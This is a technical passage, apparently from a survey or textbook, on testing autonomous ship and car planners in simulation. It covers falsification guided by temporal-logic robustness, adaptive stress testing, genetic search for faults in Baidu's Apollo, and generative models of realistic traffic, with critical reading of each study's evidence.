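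PlannerForge's editing results, like the work of Zeng and colleagues, support using the language model to describe a change and conventional software to compute the motion. When a language model changed routes, driving styles or the number of vehicles and a traffic simulator recalculated the movements, about 95 to 98% of the edited scenarios were physically possible. With an earlier tool, in which the model wrote the vehicles' coordinates directly, only 31% were. However, once a PlannerForge scenario starts, the other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the planner, a weakness it shares with replayed recordings.

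## Searching for scenarios in which the planner breaks a rule

A constructed scenario usually fixes the other traffic's behaviour in advance, so a planner that slows down early may never encounter the intended danger. Falsification uses the planner's responses to choose the next test. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the planner came to breaking a rule, changes the behaviour of the other traffic and runs the scenario again. It stops when it finds a violation or has used up its allotted runs.

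### Robustness as a guide

Falsification is an optimisation problem. Let u stand for everything the tester can choose, such as another ship's starting position and its speed at each moment. Let η(u) be the run that results when the planner responds to u, and let φ be the formula the run must satisfy. The program searches for the permitted u that minimises the robustness ρ(φ, η(u)). If the robustness falls below zero, the scenario is a counterexample.

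Suppose own ship heads north at 5 m/s under a faulty planner that never reacts. Another ship starts 1,000 m east and 1,000 m north of it and heads west, and the rule is "always more than 200 m apart". The program may choose only the other ship's speed:

| Other ship's speed | Closest distance | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 318 m | +118 | pass |
| 7 m/s | 232 m | +32 | pass |
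| 6 m/s | 128 m | −72 | fail |

The program has reason to try 6 m/s next because the robustness values at 8 and 7 m/s show that slowing the other ship brings the two ships closer. It could not tell this from the verdicts, which are the same at both speeds.

The search program needs only the result of each run, so it can test a neural network or a supplier's software without access to its internals. A counterexample shows that the planner breaks the rule in that simulator. If the program finds no counterexample, the planner may obey the rule, or the search may have missed a violation.

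### Ways to choose the next run

Real planners make the search harder than this example suggests. A small change in another ship's speed can make the planner pass behind it instead of ahead, and the robustness then jumps. The other traffic may also make hundreds of small decisions during a run. Testers use several kinds of search, which cope with these difficulties differently:

| Method | How it chooses what to run | Works well for | Main drawback |
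|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | varies and combines the scenarios with the lowest robustness | many quantities at once | needs many runs |
| Bayesian optimisation | fits a statistical model to past runs and picks the most promising untested scenario | slow simulators and few quantities | the model becomes unreliable with many quantities |
| Tree search | builds a scenario step by step and extends the most promising beginnings | sequences of decisions | must restore or replay earlier moments |
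| Reinforcement learning | trains a program to choose the traffic's next move from the current situation | long runs and varied starting positions | needs long training for each planner |

### Predicting robustness between runs

In their 2023 paper *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues used a form of Bayesian optimisation to test whether vessel controllers complied with the COLREGs.

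A Gaussian process is a statistical model which assumes that similar scenarios have similar robustness. For any scenario that the tester has not yet run, it gives a predicted robustness and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small near scenarios that the tester has already run and grows with distance from them. The method has five steps:

1. Run a few scenarios from across the permitted range and calculate their robustness.
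2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. For every untested scenario, subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted robustness. The result is a cautious lower bound.
4. If the lower bound is positive everywhere, stop and report that the planner satisfies the requirement at the chosen level of confidence.
5. Otherwise, run a scenario where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. Stop if it violates the requirement. If it doesn't, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

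Suppose the model predicts a robustness of +80 m with a standard deviation of 30 m for one scenario, and +120 m with a standard deviation of 90 m for another. If the lower bound is two standard deviations below the prediction, it is +20 m for the first scenario and −60 m for the second. The program runs the second because a violation there is still plausible, even though its predicted robustness is higher.

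### What "verified" depends on

A lower bound that is positive everywhere relies on predictions about scenarios that nobody has run. Suppose the planner fails only in a region that makes up 0.2% of the permitted range. The model could easily miss this region, because the scenarios around it are safe and the model predicts similar results for similar scenarios.

Thirty randomly chosen runs would miss such a region about 94% of the time. Choosing runs with the Gaussian process spreads them more sensibly, but testers can conclude that the gaps between runs are safe only if they assume that robustness changes smoothly.

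The model expresses this assumption as a length scale, roughly the distance over which results remain similar. Suppose two runs start with the other ship in positions 1,000 m apart, and both have a robustness of +80 m. Suppose also that the model expects an average of +80 m and a typical variation of 100 m around it. For a ship starting halfway between the two positions, a common version of the model gives these results:

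| Length scale | Standard deviation at the midpoint | Lower bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 17 m | +45 m | safe |
| 250 m | 98 m | −116 m | needs another run |

The same two runs therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Testers usually estimate the length scale from the runs they have already made. If none of those runs landed in the narrow region, the data look smooth and the estimated length scale is long, so the model's uncertainty can be lowest when the runs have missed the exception.

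"Verified" therefore means that the planner satisfies the requirement if robustness varies as smoothly as the model assumes. A tester can check this with extra random runs in the area that the model predicts is safe, but showing with 95% confidence that violations occupy less than 0.2% of that area would take about 1,500 runs without a violation.

### An adversary that obeys the rules

A search that controls another ship without restriction can make it chase the vessel under test until they collide, which reveals little about the planner. Müller and colleagues therefore require the other ship, which they call the adversary, to obey the collision regulations too. When the vessel under test has to give way in a crossing or while overtaking, the adversary must hold its course and speed. In a persistent head-on encounter, the adversary must turn about 20 degrees to starboard within 70 seconds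 and then hold its new course for another 70 seconds.

The adversary is otherwise free to manoeuvre within its physical limits. It can choose when and at what angle it meets own ship, but once it has a duty to stand on, it can't swerve into own ship. If own ship then breaks the give-way rule, the adversary's misconduct didn't cause the violation.

Each search starts with random positions for the two ships and for own ship's destination, all within set ranges. The program chooses the adversary's forward and turning acceleration at 100 time steps of ten seconds, which makes 200 numbers. It first has to produce an encounter, because a run without one satisfies the give-way rules vacuously. It therefore ranks the runs with this score:

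- If no persistent encounter occurred, the score is the distance from having one, plus a very large number M.
- If an encounter occurred, the score is the robustness of own ship's response.

Suppose M, the penalty added when a run has no encounter, is 1,000. A run that missed an encounter by a margin of 40 scores 1,040, and one that missed it by 5 scores 1,005. A run in which own ship gave way with a margin of 12 scores 12, and one in which it failed to give way by a margin of 3 scores −3. The search minimises the score, so it moves first towards an encounter and then towards a violation.

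The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws ten candidates, each a set of 200 numbers, from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates each one and ranks them. It then moves the distribution towards the best candidates and reshapes it to favour combinations of numbers that ranked well. The program runs up to ten rounds, so each search uses at most 100 simulations. That is too few to learn much about how 200 numbers interact, but the search takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training.

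### Training on counterexamples

Müller and colleagues use the search to improve a planner as well as to test it. After every 5,000 training steps, the program searches for rule violations by the current planner from six new starting situations. It adds all six resulting scenarios, including any without a violation, to a pool of the 100 most recent, on which the planner trains. Repeating the search during training targets the weaknesses that the planner still has.

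They compared this planner with a baseline trained on 10,000 random scenarios. They trained five planners of each kind from different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, then tested all of them on another 10,000 random scenarios. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation across the five seeds in brackets:

| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained with falsification |
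|---|---|---|
| Runs with a persistent encounter | 31.5% | 42.9% |
| Crossing rule obeyed | 93% (4.7) | 96% (4.4) |
| Head-on rule obeyed | 96% (5.9) | 98% (1.9) |
| Overtaking rule obeyed | 78% (29.1) | 94% (2.9) |

The compliance rates cover only encounters in which own ship had to give way. The improvements for crossings and head-on encounters are small compared with the variation between seeds, so five seeds are too few to show that they are real. Even the 16-point gain for overtaking could be partly due to chance.

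Training also became more consistent, which is the stronger result. The five baseline planners obeyed the overtaking rule in 78% of encounters on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so at least one of them must have obeyed it in fewer than half of its encounters. The standard deviation among the falsification-trained planners was a tenth as large. A developer normally deploys one trained planner, so a method that sometimes produces a very bad one is risky even if its average is acceptable.

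The increase in encounters is harder to interpret. Both kinds of planner faced the same test scenarios, so the difference came from how they steered. The scoring during training may have contributed, because a planner could score more by entering an encounter and resolving it correctly than by avoiding it early. It gained 3 points for obeying a give-way rule, lost 3 for breaking one and got none if no persistent encounter arose. Müller and colleagues write that a planner should neither avoid encounters nor create them deliberately, since both can keep it from reaching its destination.

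The comparison also doesn't equalise computing effort. Training lasted 5 million steps, so the program carried out about 1,000 rounds of six searches. At up to 100 simulations per search and 100 steps per simulation, that could add 60 million simulated steps, twelve times as many as in training. A baseline that used the same effort to generate many more random scenarios and keep those with encounters might have closed some of the gap.

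A tester can't judge the finished planner on counterexamples used to train it, because the planner may have learned to handle those particular scenarios without learning the general rule. New counterexamples from the same search are a better test, but they underrepresent the same kinds of scenario as the training set. If the search seldom produces slow overtaking encounters, for example, the planner gets little practice with them and the test rarely checks them.

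Müller and colleagues therefore generated their test scenarios without the search. They drew the starting positions from the same ranges as before and chose the adversary's accelerations at random. These scenarios resemble the baseline's training data more than they resemble the counterexamples, so the test if anything favoured the baseline, and the falsification-trained planner still did well. The paper doesn't report a new search against the trained planners, which would show how easily an adversary can still make them fail.

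The experiment also simulated only two power-driven vessels on open water. Other kinds of vessel, such as sailing yachts, follow different rules. Müller and colleagues leave trials with real vessels to future work.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure instead of the most severe violation. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015, using tree search to test a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method later contributed to the evidence for the system's certification. Koren and colleagues applied it to cars approaching pedestrians at a crossing, where reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search did, and more efficiently.

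The method treats the behaviour of the other traffic, and sometimes sensor errors, as random disturbances with known probabilities. A learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- If the run ends in a failure, it earns a fixed reward.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the vessel was from failing.
- At every other step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely choices cost more.

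Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program gets the highest score for the failure with the highest overall probability. Suppose another boat's heading normally varies around its initial course with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Compared with holding that course exactly, ten steps at 5 degrees off lower the score by 1.25 points, and ten steps at 30 degrees off lower it by 45. If both paths lead to a collision, the program gets a higher score for the 5-degree path.

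In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied the method to milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022. They tested an earlier version of the ferry's navigation software in simulation. The software keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. It updates its estimate of their positions every four seconds.

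Once a second, the learning program chose a target speed and heading for another vessel and added errors to the ferry's estimate of its position. At first, in most of the collisions it found, the other vessel rammed the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues decided that these were not failures of collision avoidance and counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. This removed many unfair cases, but it also excluded any collision in which the ferry created the danger by stopping directly in front of a boat that couldn't stop in time.

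The new definition didn't remove every unfair scenario. In one collision, a vessel travelling at about 4.6 m/s turned from west to south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before impact. The ferry was moving at 0.73 m/s, could not leave its path and would have updated the vessel's position only once or twice in that time. Probably no speed change could have prevented this collision. Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that the other vessels often behaved irrationally.

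The program recorded a collision when the ferry entered a zone extending 22.5 to 32.5 m from the centre of the other vessel. The zone allows for the size of both vessels but also includes a safety margin, so some of these collisions would have been near misses.

Vatle and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations in which the program had full access to the simulator's state and another 50,000 in which it could choose only the random seeds. They found 4,493 failures with full access and 4,035 without it, so an outside tester can use the method on a closed simulator and find only about 10% fewer failures. The results don't show how much the learning helped, because the comparison didn't include randomly steered traffic. They also don't measure the ferry's failure rate in service, because the program was trying to cause failures.

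The search favours behaviour that is likely under the probabilities it is given. Vatle and colleagues chose the distributions of speed and heading by hand for each scenario, so the "most likely" collision is the most likely under their assumptions and may not be the most common one in Trondheim's canal.

### When the tested system changes

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a stress tester trained on one collision-avoidance system would work on another. In co-simulation, separate programs model the parts of a ship, such as its hull, engine, rudder and autopilot, and exchange values at set times. A supplier can provide a model of its equipment without revealing the code, but the stress tester then receives data on only part of what is happening in the simulation.

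The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple. If another ship was about to pass too close, the system reduced its own ship's throttle to half and made a fixed turn to starboard. It could respond to only one ship at a time. Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness and gave the stress tester two ships to exploit it, so the study measures how well the method finds a known weakness.

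The stress tester steered each ship by placing up to five waypoints, each turning the ship by at most 30 degrees. Its reward favoured courses that would intercept own ship and penalised abrupt changes between waypoints. Steering by waypoints prevents the constant small corrections that make simulated ships seem to chase their target. But the attacking ships had no collision avoidance and did not have to follow the COLREGs, unlike the adversary of Müller and colleagues, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

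Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods, training each five times on 100 starting situations. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning methods. Recurrent PPO adds a memory of earlier observations, which should help when the simulator hides part of its state. The table shows how many of the 100 situations ended in a collision with own ship:

| Learning method | Average | Lowest | Highest |
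|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8 | 64 | 69 |
| PPO | 65.2 | 58 | 71 |
| SAC | 51.8 | 43 | 57 |

Over five training runs, recurrent PPO and PPO differed by an average of only 1.6 collisions. In the first run, recurrent PPO caused 68 collisions and PPO 58, which suggested that memory was a large advantage. Recurrent PPO gave more consistent results, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it finds more failures. More repetitions would have taken a lot of computing time, since a typical run took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

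All these scores come from the situations used for training, so they don't measure how well the stress testers would do on new ones. A third of the situations ended without a collision, but in some of these the attacking ships were too slow or too far away to reach own ship. We can therefore infer little from that third about how often the collision-avoidance system would succeed.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance turn from starboard to port and ran the same stress tester again. Collisions fell from 68 to 19. They trained the stress tester for another 10 million steps, with each simulation using the old or the new version at random. It then caused 55 collisions against either version.

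The drop from 68 to 19 overstates how much safer the new version was. The stress tester had learned to exploit a ship that turned to starboard, and most of the improvement disappeared once it had trained against the new version. When a developer updates a planner, the old counterexamples can show whether the update fixed those particular faults, but testers have to repeat the search before concluding that the new version is safer.

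### Searching a road planner

Several groups have searched for faults in Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents AVUnit, a framework that lets testers write their own requirements in signal temporal logic, for example that the car must always stay at least 1 m from a particular vehicle. Earlier tools mostly looked for breaches of a fixed requirement, such as avoiding collisions.

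AVUnit uses a genetic search guided by robustness. Its other search mode looks for different ways to violate the same requirement. For example, a car can break a rule to slow down and stay in its lane by speeding up, leaving the lane, or both. Without such a mode, a search can report the same fault hundreds of times with slightly different positions. Zhou and colleagues found 19 kinds of problems in Apollo, which performed poorly at complex junctions and when changing lanes.

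*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the source code of Apollo 7.0 to decide what to test. At each moment, Apollo's planner assigns the car to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights, and the scene determines which parts of the planner run. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They could test 30, because many of the others required map information or settings that their simulator setup didn't provide.

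They combined these transitions with the behaviour of one other vehicle travelling in the same direction. This vehicle could start in any of eight positions around the car, keep its lane or move into or out of the car's lane, and speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Removing combinations that were unlikely to interfere with the car left 32 types of behaviour, which produced 712 starting scenarios when paired with the transitions.

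For each scenario, the genetic search changed the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. It ran the new versions in a simulator and kept the highest-scoring ones for the next round. The score combined the average distance between the vehicles, the car's average distance from the centre of its lane and the average angle between the car and the lane. The program recorded a failure if the car hit something, stood still for too long or didn't complete its mission, such as reaching a destination or making an emergency stop.

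A search that scores scenarios by average distance alone can rank a harmless run as more dangerous than a crash. If a car follows another at a steady 12 m, the average distance is 12 m. If the gap shrinks steadily from 40 m to zero and the cars collide, the average is 20 m. Robustness uses the smallest gap instead, so it ranks the crash as worse. The program still records every crash it simulates, but scoring by the average may steer it towards less useful scenarios afterwards.

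The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures. By comparing Apollo's internal messages with the simulator data, Kim and colleagues grouped these into 156 cases and then into 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In the rest, which a test that looked only for collisions would have missed, the car got stuck or failed to complete its mission.

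Several of the faults involved ordinary manoeuvres:

- **A failed lane change.** Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no more than 3.8 m apart, based on a lane width of 3.5 m and a tolerance of 0.3 m. On one road, they were 3.88 m apart. The car never changed lane, missed its turn and gave no warning.
- **A permanent stop at a stop sign.** Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, which it ignores when the car may proceed. In one run, it recalculated the route after the front of the car had crossed the line. The planner then switched to ordinary lane following, which had no instruction to ignore the wall, and the car never moved again.
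- **A collision with a stationary car.** Apollo detected the car reliably only from about 20 m away, but hard braking would have needed about 6.5 m. The part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented the car from braking at full strength.

Kim and colleagues corrected four of the 15 root causes. The failures disappeared, and further tests showed no obvious side effects. This is good evidence that they identified the causes correctly. Correcting the other 11 would have required new functions or changes to the planner's optimisation or design, which could have caused faults elsewhere.

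Kim and colleagues also compared SafePlanner with simpler methods over several hours. SafePlanner found 10 distinct faults and random testing found 4. The program found 7 with only the systematic starting scenarios and 7 with only the genetic search, so both parts seem to help. But they don't report repeated runs, and because the search depends on chance, the ranking could differ in another run.

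With access to Apollo's code, the researchers could check what the search had missed. The tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decision branches in the measured parts of the planner. For example, when turning right at a traffic light, Apollo has a stage in which the car creeps forward. The tests never ran this stage because the simulated car always exceeded the speed at which the planner skips it. None of the 520 failures could therefore have come from a fault in that stage, however many times the search varied the other vehicle.

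## Generating realistic traffic from recorded data

A formula restricts only the quantities it mentions. Suppose a formula requires another car to move from the left lane to the middle of the right lane within four seconds. The car could satisfy it by waiting 2.5 seconds and then crossing the 3.5 m between the lane centres in the remaining 1.5 seconds. If it sped up sideways for half of that time and slowed down for the other half, it would need a lateral acceleration of 4 × 3.5 / 1.5² ≈ 6.2 m/s². Tyres have enough grip for this on a dry road, but hardly any driver would try it. Spreading the lane change over the full four seconds would also satisfy the formula and would take only about 0.9 m/s².

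Engineers can add a limit on sideways acceleration, but they would then need more limits on weaving, braking without a reason and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The same problem arises at sea. A search program that chooses a new acceleration every ten seconds can produce manoeuvres that are within a ship's physical limits but that no crew would make. If a planner fails against such traffic, its developer learns little about how it would cope with real drivers or crews.

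Recordings contain few dangerous encounters but plenty of ordinary motion. A generative model, a program trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data, can learn this motion and produce as many tracks as a tester wants. The tester has to create the dangerous encounters, either by choosing which tracks meet or by steering the model while it generates them.

### Ship tracks from the Singapore Strait

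*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (Sun, Zhao and Fu, 2026) creates dangerous encounters by choosing which ship tracks to combine. The study, from Singapore's public research agency A\*STAR, used one year of AIS records from an area of about 6 by 4 km in the Singapore Strait. Ships leaving port head south through this area, and others arrive from the west and turn north into port. After cleaning, the data contained 1,094 northbound tracks of 15 minutes and 2,310 southbound tracks of 10 minutes, with one position every ten seconds. No ship appeared in both the training data and the test data.

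For each route, they trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a track into a code, here 100 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a track. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number instead of a single value. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the track from codes drawn at random within that spread, so similar codes come to produce similar tracks. The program then builds encounters in five steps:

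1. **Generate.** It picks a recorded track at random, draws a new code from the range the encoder gave for that track, and decodes it. This produces 1,000 variations on recorded tracks for each route.
2. **Correct.** It shifts and rescales the new tracks so that their average position at each moment and their overall spread come close to those of the recorded ones.
3. **Pair.** It takes 192 tracks from each route and tries every combination. Crossing and head-on encounters use one track from each route, and overtaking encounters use two from the same route.
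4. **Shift in time.** It starts one ship up to 300 seconds earlier or later than the other, in steps of 30 seconds. If one ship reaches the crossing point after 400 seconds and the other after 250, delaying the second by 150 seconds brings them there together.
5. **Filter.** It keeps only the pairs that come dangerously close in the intended type of encounter.

The 21 time shifts turn 36,864 pairs from the two routes into 774,144 candidates. To pass the filter, the ships must come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) of each other. At some earlier moment, both must be in the area that the routes share, no more than 0.5 nautical miles apart, with a DCPA of at most 0.5 nautical miles and a TCPA of at most 600 seconds. The angle between their courses must also be close to 90 degrees for crossings, close to 180 degrees for head-on encounters and small for overtaking.

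Each scenario includes the 100 seconds before and after the closest approach, when the tester judges how the planner avoids the other ship. The earlier part of the track tests ordinary route-following, and the later part tests the return to the route.

Sun and colleagues describe their example encounters, which have a DCPA of about 93 m, as close but collision-free. That distance is between two points, and the generated tracks contain no ship sizes. Half of the recorded southbound ships were more than 183 m long, so another ship crossing 93 m from the middle of one of them could hit its bow. A tester who adds hulls to these tracks should therefore check which encounters are already collisions.

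### Comparison with other models

Sun and colleagues compared their generator with ten other neural networks on tracks from the test ships. The table shows four of their seven measures. Coverage is the area of the rectangle around all the generated tracks divided by the area of the rectangle around the real ones. It should be close to 1. Lower values are better for the other measures, each of which has its own scale.

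| Measure | Route | Full method | Without the correction step | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | northbound | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| | southbound | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Difference between the distributions of tracks | northbound | 0.019 | 1.790 | 0.534 |
| | southbound | 0.021 | 2.085 | 0.023 |
| Difference in the shape of tracks | northbound | 6.67 | 6.71 | 7.19 |
| | southbound | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.64 |
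| Average position error | northbound | 2.46 | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| | southbound | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

The full method ranked first on the first three measures but only seventh and eighth of eleven on position error. The poor ranking is not a serious weakness, because position error is an average over every pair of generated and real tracks, so a model can keep it low by producing only typical tracks. On the northbound route, the model with the lowest error covered just 24% of the area.

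Much of the method's lead comes from the correction step. Without it, the autoencoder would rank seventh and ninth on the difference between distributions. The correction directly adjusts the tracks' average and spread, so it improves measures that depend on them. It could be applied to the output of any model, but the comparison includes corrected results only for Sun and colleagues' own. The autoencoder keeps its small lead in the shape of tracks without the correction, so it seems to have learned something about how ships move along these routes.

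### Two ships that ignore each other

In real traffic, a crew that expects to reach a crossing point at the same time as another ship usually slows down or turns several minutes beforehand. The filter selects pairs of tracks in which this did not happen. Each track may be plausible on its own, but together they show two crews coming within 93 m of each other without responding.

Conversely, a model trained on tracks of ships that were avoiding others can generate a ship that turns when there is no other ship to avoid. The recorded tracks include such ships, one of them the southbound ship in an encounter that Sun and colleagues show as typical of the area. Pairing also loses the conditions that ships in a real encounter share. For example, it can combine a ship that had the tidal current behind it with one from a day when the current ran the other way.

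In a test, the planner controls one ship and the other follows its generated track, so most of the limits of replayed AIS tracks apply here too. The main difference is that a recorded ship almost always gives way when the planner's ship is the stand-on vessel. The generated ship never responds, so the encounter becomes an emergency unless the planner acts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't fully capture how ships interact, and plan to add closed-loop simulation and expert review.

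### Steering a diffusion model of road traffic

For road traffic, many researchers use diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) combines a diffusion model with signal temporal logic. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded sequence of accelerations and turning rates. A neural network learns to recover the original from the noisy version, a map and the recent movements of nearby cars. To generate new traffic, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in 100 steps. A simple vehicle model converts the result into positions, so the car can't slide sideways or jump.

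Guidance changes the sequence during these steps. After each step, the program calculates the robustness of a formula on the unfinished sequence and how a small change in each acceleration and turning rate would affect that robustness. For example, if the formula is "always below 13 m/s" and the car would reach 12, 13 and then 15 m/s, the robustness is −2, and reducing the accelerations before the third moment would raise it. The program makes a limited change in that direction, then continues removing noise, which pulls the sequence back towards ordinary driving. It generates several candidates and keeps the one that satisfies the formula best.

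Zhong and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes, which contains 5.5 hours of driving, and simulated 100 scenes for 20 seconds each. Lower values are better throughout the table. The realism error measures how much the simulated distributions of acceleration and jerk differ from the recorded ones, and "crashed" includes leaving the road.

| Rule | Violation without and with guidance | Realism error without and with guidance | Cars that crashed without and with guidance |
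|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below a speed limit | 1.38 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 30% → 16% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.66 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.86 | 30% → 18% |
| Reach a given point | 7.05 → 1.94 | 0.40 → 0.56 | 30% → 39% |

Guidance greatly reduced violations of all three rules. It also made the traffic slightly more realistic when the rule required normal behaviour, such as keeping to a speed limit, but less realistic when the rule required something unusual. Simpler methods did worse, which supports using a trained model as a source of plausible motion. For example, when Zhong and colleagues adjusted the output of a network that imitates drivers to reach the given point, it satisfied the rule about as well, but its realism error was 1.16 and 47% of the cars crashed.

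More worryingly, without any guidance, 30% of the generated cars crashed or left the road within 20 seconds. Human drivers do so far less often, so a collision in generated traffic may come from a model error rather than a realistic hazard.

### Steering towards danger

The program can produce dangerous traffic by rewarding closeness instead of safety. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) first ranks the cars by how soon each would collide with another if nothing changed. It then steers the highest-ranked cars towards nearby cars that the program doesn't control, and penalises leaving the road. Its model is related to diffusion but produces a sequence in one step instead of 100. It took 49 seconds per scene, compared with 18 minutes for the slowest diffusion model tested.

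The table shows the trade-off between danger and realism for four methods, including STRIVE, an earlier method that searches a trained traffic model for near-collisions, and CTG, the method of Zhong and colleagues. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are relative to the other results in the paper, so a danger score of 1 means that a result had the most scenes with collisions, not that every scene had one.

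| Method | Danger, 2 cars steered | Danger, 10 cars steered | Realism, 2 cars steered | Realism, 10 cars steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| CCDiff | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| CTG | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RiskFlow | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

STRIVE produced the most collisions and the least realistic traffic, while RiskFlow did the reverse. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this trade-off as a recurring tension in the field. It comes partly from how realism is scored, because half of the score depends on how far cars stray from their recorded paths. Any departure therefore lowers the score, even one that a real driver might have made.

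Li and colleagues also ran the models with parts of the method removed. With five controlled cars, guidance did not increase the share of scenes with a collision in either model. A diffusion model had collisions in 48% of scenes without guidance, 33% when guided towards other cars, and 46% when the penalty for leaving the road was added. RiskFlow's own model had collisions in 49% of scenes without guidance and 46% with it. The penalty reduced how often cars left the road, from 2.0% to 0.9% of the time for RiskFlow's model.

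Most of these collisions probably came from errors in the models, since ordinary city driving doesn't produce a crash in half of all short scenes. Li and colleagues also count a collision between any two cars, even if neither is the vehicle under test. To use such scenes, a tester needs to check separately that the vehicle under test is involved and could have avoided the crash, as Zeng and colleagues do in their specifications.

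### Cars that react to the planner

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that cars replayed from recordings don't respond to the planner, while cars that follow a simple formula, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, yield too readily. A planner that pushes into every gap may do well among formula-driven cars because those cars always brake.

A learned traffic agent is a simulated road user whose movements come from a model trained on recorded data. In the public challenge that Montali and colleagues set up, a simulator has to move up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds. Every tenth of a second, the model receives the current positions of everyone in the scene and chooses each agent's next movement, so if the vehicle under test brakes, the car behind can brake too.

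The challenge requires the traffic model to be separate from the model that drives the autonomous vehicle, so that a tester can later substitute a real planner. It also forbids agents from using information about what the vehicle will do next. Some entrants generated complete futures and then discarded those with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions caused by the autonomous vehicle, making the vehicle look safer than it is.

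Researchers train these agents mainly by imitation or by self-play, in which many copies of an agent learn by driving among each other. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares the two on the challenge's realism score, which runs from 0 to 1. Agents trained by self-play alone scored 0.68, and adding some human data raised the score to 0.725. An imitation model scored 0.755, but it collided more often and reached its destination less often.

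Realistic agents can also be hard to direct. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) notes that models without controls for directing agents dominate the top of the challenge's 2025 ranking. A tester who needs a particular cut-in may have to accept somewhat less realistic traffic.

### The Intelligent Sailing Model

Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) write in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* that ships have had no standard model like the Intelligent Driver Model. Their maritime counterpart, the Intelligent Sailing Model (ISM), uses formulas from Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 rule set to determine what a ship should do, rather than learning from recordings.

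An ISM ship starts with a list of waypoints, the points it has to pass on its way. Once a second, a program checks whether the ship is in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter. If it has to give way and the encounter lasts longer than a set reaction time, the program inserts new waypoints. In a crossing, these have the following effect:

1. The ship turns at least 45 degrees to starboard. If the other ship lies further to starboard than that, it turns towards the other ship's current position, so that it will pass behind.
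2. It then sails at right angles to its original course until the other ship is far enough behind it.
3. It returns to its original heading, and once the other ship is clear, continues to its next waypoint.

A stand-on ship keeps its course and speed. In every case, a controller looks 90 seconds ahead and finds the accelerations and turning rates that follow the waypoints most closely within the ship's limits. This separation lets a tester use the same rules for different ships. Krasowski and colleagues tested a 175 m container ship and a 305 m tanker that turns only about a quarter as fast:

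| Other ship | Scenarios | Collisions, container ship | Collisions, tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also an ISM ship | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a fixed path | 2,000 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Follows a recorded AIS track | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The 49 recorded encounters are too few to show much, since a ship that collided in 6% of such encounters would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 49 without a collision. The 2,000 scenarios with two ISM ships are better evidence that the model can produce traffic without collisions.

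When both ships used the model, the container ship obeyed all the formal rules in 95% of scenarios and the tanker in 83%. The tanker often turned correctly but too slowly to meet the crossing rule's time limit. Allowing it another 15 seconds raised its compliance rate to 92%.

In all the collisions with ships on fixed paths, the ISM ship was the stand-on vessel. The model has no emergency mode, so the ISM ship held its course while the other ship failed to give way. If a planner under test gives way too late, the ISM ship will hold its course into a collision that a real crew might have prevented. The planner has still violated the give-way rule, but the simulation would overstate how often such a failure ends in a collision.

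Krasowski and colleagues tested whether their traffic, which they call realistic, obeys the rules and avoids collisions, but they did not compare its turns or passing distances with those of recorded ships. Real crews turn earlier or later than a formula requires, agree on manoeuvres by radio and sometimes make mistakes. The model also covers only power-driven vessels on the open sea and leaves out wind and waves.

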